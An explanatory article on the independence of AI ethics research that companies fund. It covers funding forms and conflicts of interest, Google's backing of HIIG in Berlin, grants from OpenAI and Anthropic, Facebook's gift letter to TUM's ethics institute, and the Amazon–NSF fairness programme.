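# Company-funded AI ethics centres and programmes, and the dispute over their independence

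## What are company-funded AI ethics centres and programmes?

A company-funded AI ethics centre is a university institute that studies the ethics of artificial intelligence and gets much of its money from a firm that builds or uses AI. Its researchers might study bias in automated decisions, privacy, or how chatbots affect the people who confide in them. Companies also fund this work through grant programmes, in which academics from many universities compete for awards. In the two best-known cases, both from 2019, Facebook provided $7.5 million for an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, and Amazon co-funded a programme on fairness in AI with the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that pays for much of the country's basic research.

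Critics and defenders of these arrangements argue mostly about independence. Journalists at the New Statesman found that such funding tends to come with guarantees of academic freedom. Yet the firm under study is often also the main funder. A guarantee can be a contract clause, a standing university policy or just a sentence in a press release, and these protect academic freedom to very different degrees.

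### Why companies pay and universities accept

Technology companies came under pressure for several reasons in 2018. In March, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. That year the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis software got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong up to a third of the time, but made almost no mistakes with lighter-skinned men. The European Union's new data protection law took effect in May, and in June the European Commission appointed a group of experts to draft ethics guidelines for AI. A company under such pressure could want outside advice on its products, a better reputation, and some say in the research that regulators would read.

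Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, and a single grant can serve all of them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is fairly open about combining them. In *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), the company says the money is meant both to inform the design of its products for teenagers and to help answer questions facing policymakers and regulators.

Universities are short of money for this work. In December 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million for studies of AI and mental health and received more than 1,000 entries within three weeks, according to its *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). The full $2 million would come to about $2,000 per entry. Public funders would need much larger budgets to meet demand on that scale.

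Company programmes can attract researchers with data and computing power as well as money. Records of how people use a chatbot sit on the developer's servers, and an academic who wants to study them needs the developer's permission. Computing power is also scarce. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million worth of it to British AI safety research over five years. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) reported that the pledge consists of access through Nvidia's own cloud partners, and that the parties had agreed nothing when it was announced. Support of this kind can make a researcher more dependent on a company than cash does, because money from another funder will not replace a dataset that only one firm holds.

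### The forms of support

An **unrestricted gift** is money that a donor gives a university without specifying a research task or requiring a result in return. American universities check closely what counts as one, partly for tax reasons. Under the rules in Columbia University's *Can my agreement be a gift?*, a donor cannot direct or review hiring, steer research towards a point of view, or receive technical reports, data or analysis. UIDP is a body in which universities and companies work out common contract terms. Its guidance, *Contract Accord 11*, also rules out previews of publications and any right to take the money back.

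An "unrestricted" gift can still come with some conditions. UIDP's guidance lets the company name a broad purpose or a particular department. The University of Michigan accepts periodic progress reports to the donor, which is hard to reconcile with Columbia's ban on technical reports. Michigan also requires that a company's contribution be irrevocable "once made", so if a company has promised five annual payments and made two, the rule protects only those two. Whether the company can withhold the other three depends on the agreement, and no rule about gifts obliges a donor to give again.

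**Sponsored research** is done under a contract that specifies the project and often what the sponsor receives. Boston University's *Gift or Sponsored Agreement?* lists the usual signs, including a fixed period and intellectual property rights for the funder. Michigan also lists the right to review papers before publication. Harvard's *Policy on Distinguishing Gifts vs Sponsored Awards* treats funding as sponsored, rather than a gift, when the work serves the funder's main business or mission.

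The Economic Research Exchange, for which OpenAI (2026) invited proposals in June, is a recent arrangement close to this type. Each project receives $25,000 for the lead researchers, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. The researchers control study design and analysis, but they must share intermediate findings with OpenAI's economists. OpenAI also reviews their work before publication for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three grounds are fairly ordinary when a company lends out private data. "Appropriate context" is much broader, and the call for proposals does not specify what happens if the researchers and the company disagree about it.

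Strictly speaking, an **endowed chair or institute** has a capital sum whose investment income pays for a professor or research group indefinitely. Universities can treat this money as a gift even if the donor names the field. Southern Utah University, for instance, allows gifts restricted to a professorship or to research in a defined area. The donor then has influence mostly at the start, in choosing the subject. Many institutes that carry a company's name have no endowment and depend on funding that ends after a few years, on a date their directors know in advance.

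In a **co-funded public programme**, a government agency runs a grant competition and a company pays part of the awards. NSF chooses proposals through merit review, in which outside experts assess them and agency staff recommend which to fund. This separates the company from the researcher, to a degree that depends on who wrote the call for proposals and what rights the company gets over the results.

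The table gives the typical position for each form. Individual agreements depart from it.

| Form | Who chooses the topics | Who picks the researchers | Who can stop the money | What the company receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift | The university, within any broad purpose the donor names | The university | Nobody, for money already paid; the company can decline to renew | Public credit, sometimes progress reports |
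| Sponsored research | The company and the researchers, in the contract | The company, by deciding which project to fund | Either side, on the contract's terms | Results, and often patent rights or early sight of papers |
| Endowed chair or institute | The donor sets the field; the academics choose within it | The university | Nobody, for a paid-up endowment; the company, when a fixed-term grant ends | Often its name on the post, and a lasting tie to the group |
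| Co-funded public programme | The agency, sometimes together with the company | The agency | The agency, for an award; the company, for its share of future rounds | Public credit, and any rights that the call grants |

### Conflict of interest and ethics washing

A researcher has a conflict of interest when a second interest, such as continued funding, could sway their judgement, whether or not it does.

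In a hypothetical case, a firm that sells software for screening job applicants pays two junior salaries in a philosopher's research group. Shortly before the grant is due for renewal, the philosopher has to decide which of two defensible measures of fairness to put at the centre of a paper. The software looks acceptable by only one of them, and after thinking about it honestly, she picks that one. She might have picked it without the grant, but neither she nor her readers can check. She had a conflict of interest before she chose, and would have had it whichever measure she picked. Saying so is therefore not an accusation, and her honesty does not remove the conflict. A university can deal with it only by changing the situation, for example by having someone with no stake in the grant choose the measure.

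Critics accuse a company of ethics washing when they believe it talks about or funds ethics to look responsible, or to hold off regulation, without changing its conduct. A 2024 literature review, quoted in USC's *Who's Shaping Tomorrow's AI Ethics?* (2025), found that scholars doubted that companies' statements about ethical AI match their daily business, and tended to see companies' ethics activity as a bid for legitimacy.

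Grant terms and disclosure forms can reveal a conflict of interest, but assessing a charge of ethics washing requires looking at what the company did with its products and lobbying after it paid. Either problem can occur without the other. A firm could sincerely want criticism and still leave its grantees with a conflict. It could also fund a fully independent institute, ignore everything the institute publishes, and still get credit for funding it. Strong guarantees of independence don't prevent this, and may even make the credit more valuable.

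### The Google-funded institute in Berlin

Companies were funding institutes of this kind before AI became a common concern. In July 2011 Google announced that it would fund a Berlin institute on the internet and society, with the Humboldt University, the University of the Arts and the Social Science Research Center as partners. It was to study subjects including internet governance, constitutional law, innovation and media governance, according to The Next Web's *Google to fund new research into how the Internet affects society* (2011). The institute became the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), which now also has a research focus on AI.

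Google had given the institute at least €9 million by March 2018, according to *Google's Academic Influence in Europe*, a report by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of the company. The report notes that the institute opened after German politicians had begun to worry about Google's power, and that many of its roughly 240 papers dealt with matters central to Google's profits. Neither point is strong evidence of bias, because an institute for internet policy would write about copyright and privacy whoever paid for it. More seriously, the report alleges that policy executives across Google's European programme helped to conceive research groups and acted as liaisons to steer their priorities. It also lists chairs that Google endowed in France, Spain, Belgium and Poland, often held by academics whose earlier work suited the company. If that is right, Google could fund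 people who already agreed with it and had no need to change anyone's mind.

Under HIIG's *Fundraising Governance* (2025), funders have no influence on research or hiring, HIIG publishes all results, and no funder has a claim to exploit them. These rules are part of every funding agreement, which makes them much firmer than a public statement of principle. But they date from 2025, and HIIG (2025) describes Google as its main funder only until 2023, so they don't show what Google agreed to in the earlier years.

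Control of the organisation is separate from control of the research. According to HIIG's *Financing* page, the institute's research directors, who hold posts at academic institutions, set the research agenda, and an international advisory board evaluates it. The institute sits under a foundation with its own supervisory board. HIIG's *Transparenzbericht für das Geschäftsjahr vom 01. Januar bis 31. Dezember 2024* (2025) lists Google's director of government affairs and public policy for the German-speaking countries as one of that board's seven members in 2024. Board members are not bound by instructions, which would protect against an order from Google's headquarters, but someone whose job is to represent Google to governments may well favour its interests without being told to. Still, this is only one seat in seven, and the board does not set the research agenda.

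Since 2025, three German foundations have jointly given HIIG core funding through a €4 million grant. Few company-funded institutes have found other funders on that scale, and HIIG took more than a decade to do so.

### AI developers as funders

OpenAI and Anthropic now pay academics directly to study the ethics and social effects of AI. An early example is OpenAI's grant to Duke University for "Making Moral AI", a project on algorithms that predict people's moral judgements. TechCrunch's *OpenAI is funding research into 'AI morality'*, from November 2024, puts the grant at $1 million over three years, ending in 2025. Duke University's *Making Moral AI* record lists no amount and runs from July 2022 to June 2026; an extension would explain the later end date. The lead researcher, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, told TechCrunch that he "will not be able to talk" about the work. He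 may be bound by a confidentiality clause, or may only want to publish first. But his co-investigator, Jana Schaich Borg, listed OpenAI among the funders at the front of her slides for *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*.

In a second OpenAI-funded programme at Duke, the university kept the choice of projects for itself. The programme concerns the use of AI to speed up scientific discovery, which is related to AI ethics research but not part of it. According to Deep Tech at Duke, OpenAI provided the money, and three staff members and a faculty committee of four selected the projects, with a commitment to make all outputs public. Duke Today's *Duke Partners With OpenAI, Other Universities To Find Best Uses For AI* (2025) reported that one of the initiative's two leaders, the Duke professor Ronnie Chatterji, was also OpenAI's chief economist. This is a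 clear conflict of interest, and Chatterji is, rightly, not listed among the seven selectors.

OpenAI keeps more control over its grants for research on teenagers. The grants, announced in September 2026, total $5 million, with up to $1 million per project. A panel of OpenAI's own experts and advisers selects the projects. Proposals that involve ChatGPT may get preference, and one criterion is how well they complement OpenAI's internal research. Grantees must send the company an interim update and a final report. OpenAI encourages publication but does not require it, so unfavorable results could go unseen outside the company. But reviewers are also supposed to judge whether a project can produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favorable" to AI companies. OpenAI calls the research independent. Under Columbia's test, the money would not count as a gift because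 OpenAI requires a report.

Anthropic also offered $5 million in 2026 for tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing, with individual grants typically between $500,000 and $1.5 million, according to ICTworks. Grantees are to "work fully independently" and publish their tests as open-source projects. Open publication is a safeguard because it prevents the company from withholding the results. The announcement includes no contract terms guaranteeing independence and does not name the people who choose the grantees.

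In July 2026 Anthropic committed $200 million to its other programme, which funds outside research on policies for an economy changed by AI, mostly through grants of $5 million to $30 million. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) sets five priorities but allows proposals outside them. One topic is how governments should raise revenue from AI, including by taxing computing power and corporate profits, so economists funded to study it will be comparing taxes that Anthropic might have to pay.

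## What did Facebook pay for in Munich, and on what terms?

Facebook announced its grant to the Technical University of Munich (TUM) on 20 January 2019, ten months after the Cambridge Analytica reports. It promised $7.5 million (about 6.5 million euros) over five years for a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI). Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, confirmed the support at a technology conference in the city, according to IEAI's *Facebook supports research at TUM*. Christoph Lütge, who had held TUM's endowed chair of business ethics since 2010, was to be the institute's director.

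### The announcements

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Facebook's director of applied machine learning, announced the institute in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*. He wrote that it would be independent and would look for other funders, since this was only an "initial" grant. He also wrote that Facebook looked forward to offering "an industry perspective on academic research proposals", which would make them "more actionable and impactful", and that it might share tools and expertise, for instance on bias in algorithms.

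Comments on proposals can matter more than comments on finished papers, because a proposal settles what the researchers will study. An applicant who hears that the institute's only funder finds a project impractical may rewrite it, even if the funder has no vote. Both sides played down this concern. A TUM spokesperson told Williams (2019), in *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence*, that researchers could ignore the company's guidance and that Facebook would not sit on any of the institute's advisory boards. Facebook's spokesperson added that the institute would not have to report to the company on the selection or publication of its work. These assurances are useful, but they are binding only if the contract contains matching terms.

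TUM's *New Research Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* describes the money more simply, calling it a "gift" and saying that Facebook supports the institute "without further specifications". On a narrow reading, this means only that Facebook did not prescribe what the institute should research. The statement leaves open how Facebook would pay and whether it had any say over staff.

TUM placed the institute inside a centre for the study of technology and society that it had founded in 2012. The centre already had 58 researchers and four professorships, and Facebook's money was to pay for more research staff and a managing director. So the new institute depended on Facebook at first, but the wider centre did not.

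### Lütge's defence and the objections

Lütge gave his fullest defence in February, in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019). He said there were "clear statements" on paper that the institute was "entirely free" to spend the money on any research it liked, and that he would not have taken part otherwise. No other assurance in those first weeks referred to a written term.

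He also argued that because the money would pay for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts, not new permanent professorships, the institute would feel less pressure to win a second grant or to avoid antagonising Facebook. The argument has some merit, since a university that hires a permanent professor on five years of company money has to find the salary in year six, and the same company is the obvious source. But it is less convincing for the researchers themselves. A postdoctoral researcher whose contract ends in two years needs another job soon, and may be more careful about offending a funder than a tenured professor would be. The institute also needed new funding to outlive the grant, and Lütge was already looking for other backers.

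Lütge acknowledged that companies sometimes fund academic guidance to help them avoid regulation. He did not think this applied here, because Facebook had made clear that it was happy to accept government oversight. That is weak evidence, since a company can welcome regulation in general and still lobby against any particular rule. He was more candid about reputation than most recipients of company money. He saw nothing unethical in Facebook improving its image if the research also made algorithms fairer or safer for many people. He added that Facebook could not just hand over the money and ignore the findings, but he cited no term requiring it to act on them.

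Chris Köver, a journalist at the German digital-rights site Netzpolitik, argued in *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert* ("Why Facebook is funding an institute for ethics in Munich", 2019) that the grant had already succeeded as marketing. German news outlets had covered Facebook's commitment to ethics as soon as Sandberg announced it, which made 6.6 million euros a fairly cheap image campaign. Lütge called the arrangement a "win-win situation". Both accepted that Facebook would improve its reputation, but they differed over whether the research would be worth it. Köver's criticism doesn't depend on any flaw in the contract, because the publicity came before the institute had hired anyone.

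Two other researchers in the field were milder, and neither accused TUM of anything. Virginia Dignum of Delft University of Technology, who had worked with Lütge on guidelines for socially responsible AI, told Times Higher Education that universities needed to be "very aware" of ethics washing. She stressed that she did not know enough about the Munich institute to judge it. Raja Chatila, who directed a robotics institute in Paris, considered it "quite legitimate and positive" for industry to invest in research on ethics, so long as nobody treated the funding as an "absolution" for a company's own responsibilities.

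Julia Powles, a professor of technology law at the University of Western Australia, objected to Facebook in particular as a funder. She told Williams (2019), in *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, that some of the hardest ethical questions about AI concerned Facebook itself, because its business rested on targeting people through surveillance of their daily lives. She called funding research that helped to insulate that business "smart strategy". The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler, also quoted in the article, argued more generally that a university "abdicates its central role" when it takes a firm's money to study the ethics of practices central to that firm's business.

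Benkler objects to accepting the money at all, so no contract term could satisfy him. But an institute could take Facebook's money and still comply with his principle by studying driverless cars and medical software instead of social media, which would suit Facebook quite well. Of the two objections, only Powles's covers this case, so the choice of projects matters as much as the terms of the gift.

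### What the German authorities checked

Almost immediately, Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian state parliament, asked how TUM, a public university, would secure the institute's independence from Facebook. The science ministry replied, in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 23. Januar 2019* (2019), that Facebook had set no requirements, that the institute was fully independent in its research and teaching, and that influence by the company was "excluded". The ministry cited a planned international advisory board and TUM's fundraising code of conduct, which is binding for all donations.

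The federal government was more careful in its reply of 27 February to sixteen questions from members of the Left party, which appears in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München* (2019). It said that outside funding, including from business, does not call the independence of research into question. The university was responsible for deciding whether to accept such funding, and for protecting academic freedom. Under the constitution's division of powers, the federal government could neither answer for such decisions nor assess them. It had no details of TUM's agreement with Facebook, and no systematic overview of company-funded AI research at German universities.

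The constitutional point is sound, since the states are mainly responsible for universities. But the government's general claim about independence is hard to accept when the government did not know what companies were paying for or on what terms.

In July Osgyan tried again and asked for the wording of the contract. The ministry did not have it, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019). It nevertheless replied that universities may take company money only if the funder cannot influence the content of the research and, relying on what TUM had told it, said that this was guaranteed.

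Much of the July reply repeats the January one nearly word for word. The ministry still wrote that TUM was going to set up an advisory board, though the university had announced the board's appointment more than six weeks earlier. The only new safeguard it mentioned was a second TUM code of conduct, for research. Both official assurances that Facebook had no influence therefore came from the university that was taking the money, and the ministry gave the second while acknowledging that it did not have the contract. TUM's codes bind the university, but they do not cancel any right it has granted to a donor, and without the contract the ministry could not know whether TUM had granted one.

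### The gift letter

By January 2020 German newspapers had made parts of the agreement public. It was a gift letter that TUM and Facebook had kept confidential. Christian Kreiss, a professor at Aalen University, had already accused TUM of becoming an extension of Facebook's marketing. He discussed the letter in Berlin's Tagesspiegel, under a headline that called it a "telling secret contract". The Süddeutsche Zeitung in Munich also reported on the letter.

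According to these press accounts, the letter guaranteed only a first payment of $1.5 million, after which Facebook could stop paying at any time without giving reasons. The letter also named Lütge as director, and TUM needed Facebook's written consent to replace him.

One fifth of the advertised $7.5 million was therefore certain when the parties signed. Facebook stated only that it intended to give the other $6 million.

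The payment term would have affected the institute's planning, although it did not let Facebook choose projects, block a paper or recover money it had already paid. A doctorate in Germany usually takes at least three years, so an institute that hired doctoral researchers in 2019 needed Facebook's money in 2021 and probably 2022. Each year the director would know that the next payment depended on the company's goodwill, because the letter in effect let Facebook decide annually whether to renew the grant. This seriously weakens Lütge's argument about temporary posts, which was that the institute would feel little pressure because it did not need a second grant after five years.

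In Facebook's defence, a right to stop future payments is compatible with ordinary rules on gifts, such as the University of Michigan's. Also, if Köver was correct that Facebook was buying a better image, cutting off an ethics institute after a critical paper would have destroyed the image it had paid for. That probably protected the institute against open retaliation. It would have been less help if Facebook had quietly withdrawn and blamed budgets or given no explanation.

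The term about the director is harder to reconcile with a gift. Columbia University's rules, for example, bar donors from directing or reviewing hiring, so this clause would have disqualified the money as a gift there. The clause gave Facebook a veto over any successor to Lütge. It also gave him some protection from his own university, which could not replace him on its own without risking the grant. It did not let Facebook appoint someone else against TUM's wishes, and it did not directly affect what the institute's researchers wrote.

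A donor can have an innocent reason for such a clause. Public agencies also award grants to a named lead researcher and often have to approve a replacement, because they chose the proposal partly for that person. But those agencies openly pay for a specified project, whereas TUM had told the public that Facebook's gift came without specifications.

Lütge's opinions are relevant because a funder that can keep a sympathetic director has less need to influence one. In DWIH New York's *An Interview with Christoph Lütge*, he said that regulation of digital markets "should be approached with caution at this point" and favoured starting with ethical guidelines, a view that would have suited a company facing new laws in Europe. He also thought that the EU's data protection law, suitably revised, could become a blueprint for other parts of the world, which probably would not have pleased Facebook.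 Nothing suggests that the grant changed his mind on either subject. The worry is about which academics companies choose to fund. In *How Google quietly funds Europe's leading tech policy institutes* (Clarke, Williams and Swindels, 2021), an anonymous academic said that technology companies typically looked for uncritical academics who perhaps already shared their beliefs, and then cultivated them. That is one person's impression of several companies, but a clause that fixes the director would help a company pursue such a strategy.

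*How Big Tech Charms and Bullies European Politicians, Journalists and Academics*, written by Kayser-Bril for the research group AlgorithmWatch, summarises the Süddeutsche Zeitung's findings but gives a somewhat different version of the letter. Kayser-Bril writes that Facebook could withhold money from year to year if it did not like the institute's personnel. This seems to merge the right to stop paying with the clause about the director, and "personnel" suggests a say over all the staff, which the other accounts do not support. Kayser-Bril also writes that Facebook tried to hide its involvement. That is too strong, because although Facebook and TUM kept the terms confidential, one of Facebook's most senior executives confirmed the grant at a conference.

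Throughout 2019, TUM maintained that Facebook set no requirements for the research. The reported letter is consistent with that, and with Lütge's statement that he could spend the money on any research he liked. But Lütge also told DWIH New York that there were "no obligations whatsoever towards Facebook". When the institute opened in October, TUM (2019) went further than it had in January and described a donation "not subject to any conditions or expectations". If the press accounts are right, neither statement was accurate, because TUM had to ask Facebook's permission before replacing the institute's director. That is both an obligation and a condition, even if TUM never wanted to replace him. The Bavarian ministry's claim that Facebook could have no influence is wrong for the same reason, and the ministry could have found this out by asking TUM for the letter.

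### The institute's first projects and later funders

In June 2019, while politicians were asking about the contract, TUM's president appointed six outside experts from engineering and the social sciences to the advisory board, which was to be "centrally involved" in selecting projects (TUM, 2019). Every project had to combine engineering with social science, and at least one of the two applicants had to work at TUM. Facebook had envisaged industry representatives on the board when it announced the funding. TUM described the board's members as independent, and Lütge had promised that none would come from Facebook.

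The board was a better safeguard than most of the assurances given that year. Outsiders can check who sits on a board, and six people with no stake in the grant are harder to influence than one director who has to keep it going. But the board could only choose among the proposals it received, so it offered little protection if applicants avoided certain subjects.

TUM presented the first projects on 7 October, with total funding of about 2.3 million euros. The letter is said to have guaranteed a fifth of the grant, which would be 1.3 million euros based on TUM's figure of 6.5 million for the whole grant. That is about a million euros less than the first projects cost. Unless TUM had set aside other money for them, the institute was relying on Facebook's second payment from the day it opened.

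Four of the six projects had little to do with Facebook's main business. They dealt with ethical decisions by self-driving cars, machine learning in clinical decisions, the certification of AI software, and the monitoring of workers in networked factories. The other two concerned social media:

- One team was to build mathematical models of how hate speech and false news spread in "firestorms". It would ask who was responsible and how the process could be monitored. TUM noted in its summary that the platforms' algorithms probably played an important role.
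- Another would study whether automated messages could persuade people who spread false news to reconsider, and whether such messages would violate their privacy.

The firestorms project is evidence for Lütge's side, because the institute chose the question even though a finding that ranking algorithms were responsible would have embarrassed Facebook in 2019. The project on false news was more comfortable for a platform, since its aim was to find a remedy in users' behaviour. None of the six projects, as TUM described them, was about collecting personal data for targeted advertising, the subject Powles had in mind. Six projects are too few to show that anyone avoided it. A general institute for AI ethics had many other subjects to choose from, and TUM's strengths in engineering would have led it to study cars and factories whoever was paying.

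The institute found other supporters, as Lütge had said it would. IEAI now lists Fujitsu, IBM, the insurer Munich Re, the testing company TÜV SÜD, the EU's Horizon Europe programme and the German research ministry, and says it also receives support from TUM and the Bavarian government. With several funders, the loss of any one matters less. But some of the newer funders have their own interests in the subject. IBM sells AI systems, and TÜV SÜD tests and certifies products, so it could gain from rules that require companies to have their AI certified.

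The same list includes Meta, as Facebook's parent company has been called since 2021, among "past and current" supporters. IEAI does not say which Meta is, and gives no amounts for any supporter. The list therefore does not show whether Meta paid all five instalments, whether it gave more after the original period ended in about 2024, or what share of the budget it provided in any year. Without knowing that share, one cannot judge how much the institute had to lose by criticising Meta.

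## What part did Amazon play in the US government's fairness programme?

Two months after Facebook announced its gift to TUM, Amazon and NSF opened a joint grant competition for research on fairness in AI. Each planned to contribute up to $10 million over three years (Natarajan, 2019, *Amazon and NSF collaborate to accelerate fairness in AI research*). Prem Natarajan, a vice-president in the group that develops Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, was open about the commercial motive. He wrote that the fairness of Amazon's systems was "critical to establishing and maintaining our customers' trust", and that the company had to work closely with academics to achieve it.

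NSF gave its reasons for the partnership in *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*. It said that companies had data, computing power and staff who knew how people use AI systems in practice, and that researchers with access to more of these resources would draw better conclusions.

### The awards

NSF made 34 awards in three rounds. Ten teams won grants in early 2020 (Amazon Science, *3 questions about the Amazon–National Science Foundation collaboration on fairness in AI*). NSF (2021) announced eleven more, on subjects such as hiring, child welfare and computer vision, and NSF (2022) announced the last thirteen. Applicants in the first round could ask for $750,000 to $1.25 million over up to three years, including both NSF's and Amazon's shares.

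Outsiders cannot easily find out how much of a given award came from Amazon, a figure they would want when assessing a grantee's conflict of interest. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* states that the budgets in NSF's public database include only NSF's portion. Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon* lists amounts for the thirteen projects from 2022 that add up to about $6.3 million, although the two funders put the total at up to $9.5 million. If the listed amounts are NSF's portion, which seems likely, Amazon was to pay around a third of that round.

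One of the 2022 projects was on speech recognition, which often works badly for people with a regional or foreign accent or a disability. Mark Hasegawa-Johnson of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign led the project, which had a listed award of $500,000. His team planned tests that anyone developing a speech recogniser could run, without examining its internals, to compare how well it served different groups. A second set would examine the internals to find which sounds in a dialect caused errors. The team also planned new training methods to make a recogniser work equally well for every group in the data, and promised to release all its software. Amazon could obviously use this work in Alexa, but a critic could also run the first set of tests on Alexa and publish the scores.

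### The rules in the calls for proposals

Unlike TUM and Facebook, NSF published most of the terms of its programme before anyone applied. Under the call for proposals (NSF, 2019), each proposal would go through NSF's ordinary merit review, usually with three to ten outside experts, and a division director would act on the staff's recommendation. Amazon could not take part in the review or observe it. NSF would tell the company only how many proposals and organisations had entered, and how many proposals fell into each rating category.

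After choosing the winners, NSF would give Amazon the lead researchers' names and contact details, their institutions and the budgets they had requested from NSF. Each winner would then receive an NSF grant and a separate agreement with Amazon, which could be a contract or a gift. Applicants asked for the whole sum and learned how the funders would split it only after they had won. Henry Kautz, the NSF director whose division ran the programme, confirmed in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) that NSF alone selected the grantees and that Amazon sent its money separately.

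The call for proposals gives much less detail about Amazon's agreements. It left each funder to manage its own awards "at its own discretion", and it did not specify whether Amazon could stop paying partway through a project, the question that caused so much trouble in Munich.

Amazon's researchers could advise a project or take on its students as interns if the grantee asked or agreed, but they were not to "control or direct the research". Amazon could require phone calls, meetings, on-site reviews and project reports in a format it chose. Each team had to send someone to two meetings a year, one of them in Seattle. NSF spokesman Robert Margetta told the Seattle Times that Amazon would host the Seattle meeting, in a story that Government Technology republished as *Amazon's Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*.

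The rules on publication were strong. Grantees had to "promptly publish all results, data, and software", and could delay only to file a patent application. The call gave Amazon no right to review or block a paper. OpenAI's 2026 grants for research on teenagers have weaker rules, which only encourage publication.

Amazon got rights to use the results. Grantees who patented an invention had to give both NSF and Amazon a free, worldwide licence to it, which either could pass on to others. They also had to release their code under a permissive licence such as BSD or Apache. The call ruled out the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a product built on the code to release that product's source code too. Permissive licences have no such condition, so a company can build the code into a product and keep the rest secret. This suits Amazon's competitors as much as Amazon.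 NSF and Amazon both had to agree to any exceptions.

NSF kept nearly all of this in the last call, from NSF (2021), but changed several details:

| Subject | 2019 call | 2021 call |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each grant | $750,000 to $1.25 million | $600,000 to $1 million |
| Applicants who work for Amazon | No restriction | Only if their main post is elsewhere and they apply in that capacity |
| Software and computing | Amazon may provide it | Amazon may refer grantees to what is publicly available |
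| What grantees may tell Amazon | Only what they intend to share widely | Only what they intend to share publicly |
| Meetings of grantees | Two a year, one in Seattle | Up to two a year, one probably in Seattle, or online |

NSF described only the new grant size as a significant change from its 2020 call, so the other differences may already have been in that call. Most of them slightly reduced Amazon's involvement, but the required reports, on-site reviews, separate agreement and patent licence remained.

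### The objections

Amazon announced the programme during a dispute about the fairness of its own products. Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto and Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab had found that Amazon's face-analysis software, Rekognition, was worse than IBM's and Microsoft's at identifying the gender of women and darker-skinned people. Amazon rejected their methods and said they had not tested its latest version. According to VentureBeat's *Will Amazon's cosponsored NSF solicitation help or warp AI research*, Amazon's own tests of an updated version showed no difference in accuracy between ethnic groups. Buolamwini replied that external tests were needed because companies made claims based on internal ones. The programme would fund academics who might want to do more of these external tests.

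Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, was among the first to object. In a tweet that Packt Hub reproduced, she wrote that Amazon would "review applications and 'advise' grantees". She was wrong about the applications, which the call barred Amazon from seeing, but Amazon could advise grantees who consented. Whittaker also pointed out that Amazon sold face recognition to the police and worked for the US immigration enforcement agency. This objection is closer to a charge of ethics washing, which rules about grants could not resolve.

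Nicholas Weber, who studies research funding at the University of Washington, told the Seattle Times that corporate co-sponsors were "more or less piggybacking" on NSF's system of peer review. This seems a fair description. Amazon's money went to projects that NSF's reviewers had vetted, and its logo appeared at the top of a federal call for proposals, something Weber had never seen before. The ban on Amazon choosing projects doesn't answer his objection, because the company got these benefits without choosing any. Weber suggested to VentureBeat that Amazon "just give money" to NSF instead. NSF could then have run the same competition without the company's separate agreements, reports and site visits.

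Weber also objected that researchers who refuse Amazon's money would lose access to a federal programme in their own field. The rules did not resolve this objection, since NSF and Amazon intended to fund every selected project jointly and neither call let a winner take only the government's share. Such researchers could still apply to other NSF programmes, but Weber's colleague Bill Howe, who welcomed the new programme, called it the first "expressly focused on fairness for AI". The academics most likely to stay away were presumably those most critical of Amazon. If so, the company's involvement affected which proposals NSF received, however fair the review was.

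The same problem weakens the main defence of the programme. Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI* reports that none of the grantees contacted for it had concerns about how NSF selected projects. Grantees are well placed to know whether Amazon interfered, but they had all agreed to take its money. Brookings also disclosed that NSF and Amazon are among its donors. The article makes a better argument when it compares the programme with companies choosing and funding academics directly. NSF's selection process was an improvement on that arrangement.

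Others feared that Amazon would gain insight into research that scrutinised its products. Weber said the company would learn about the people and institutions that applied, but the call allowed it only totals for unsuccessful applicants. Grantees were more exposed, although the call told them not to put non-public information in any report, discussion or presentation for Amazon. If they obeyed, Amazon would have learned little from the reports that it could not read elsewhere. Conversations are harder to control. A team halfway through testing Rekognition might have had to host Amazon's staff for a site review, which NSF did not have to attend, and avoid mentioning its results.

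The publication rule would have required that team to publish any finding of bias. The rules did less to ensure that anyone would run such a test. Grantees might hope for internships or jobs at Amazon for their students, and both calls directed applicants to Amazon's research awards as a further source of money. Weber called this referral "completely bizarre and novel". Margetta agreed that it was new, but said that NSF wanted to connect researchers with every available funder. The awards also gave grantees another reason to stay on good terms with Amazon, even after the NSF grant ended.

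The list of projects offers some reassurance. One team, funded in 2021, planned audits in which many users of an online AI system pool data on how it treats them, to detect discrimination no single user could see. People could use that method on Amazon. NSF's short descriptions of the awards do not mention testing any Amazon product, but most of the projects concerned general methods or uses of AI in medicine and government.

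### Benkler's criticism and NSF's reply

Yochai Benkler, the Harvard law professor who objected to Facebook's funding in Munich, argued in a *Nature* commentary that industry was shaping the rules for AI, and that organisations working to make AI fair "must be publicly funded, subject to peer review and transparent to civil society", as AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* reported. The NSF programme had peer review and published rules, but it was only partly publicly funded.

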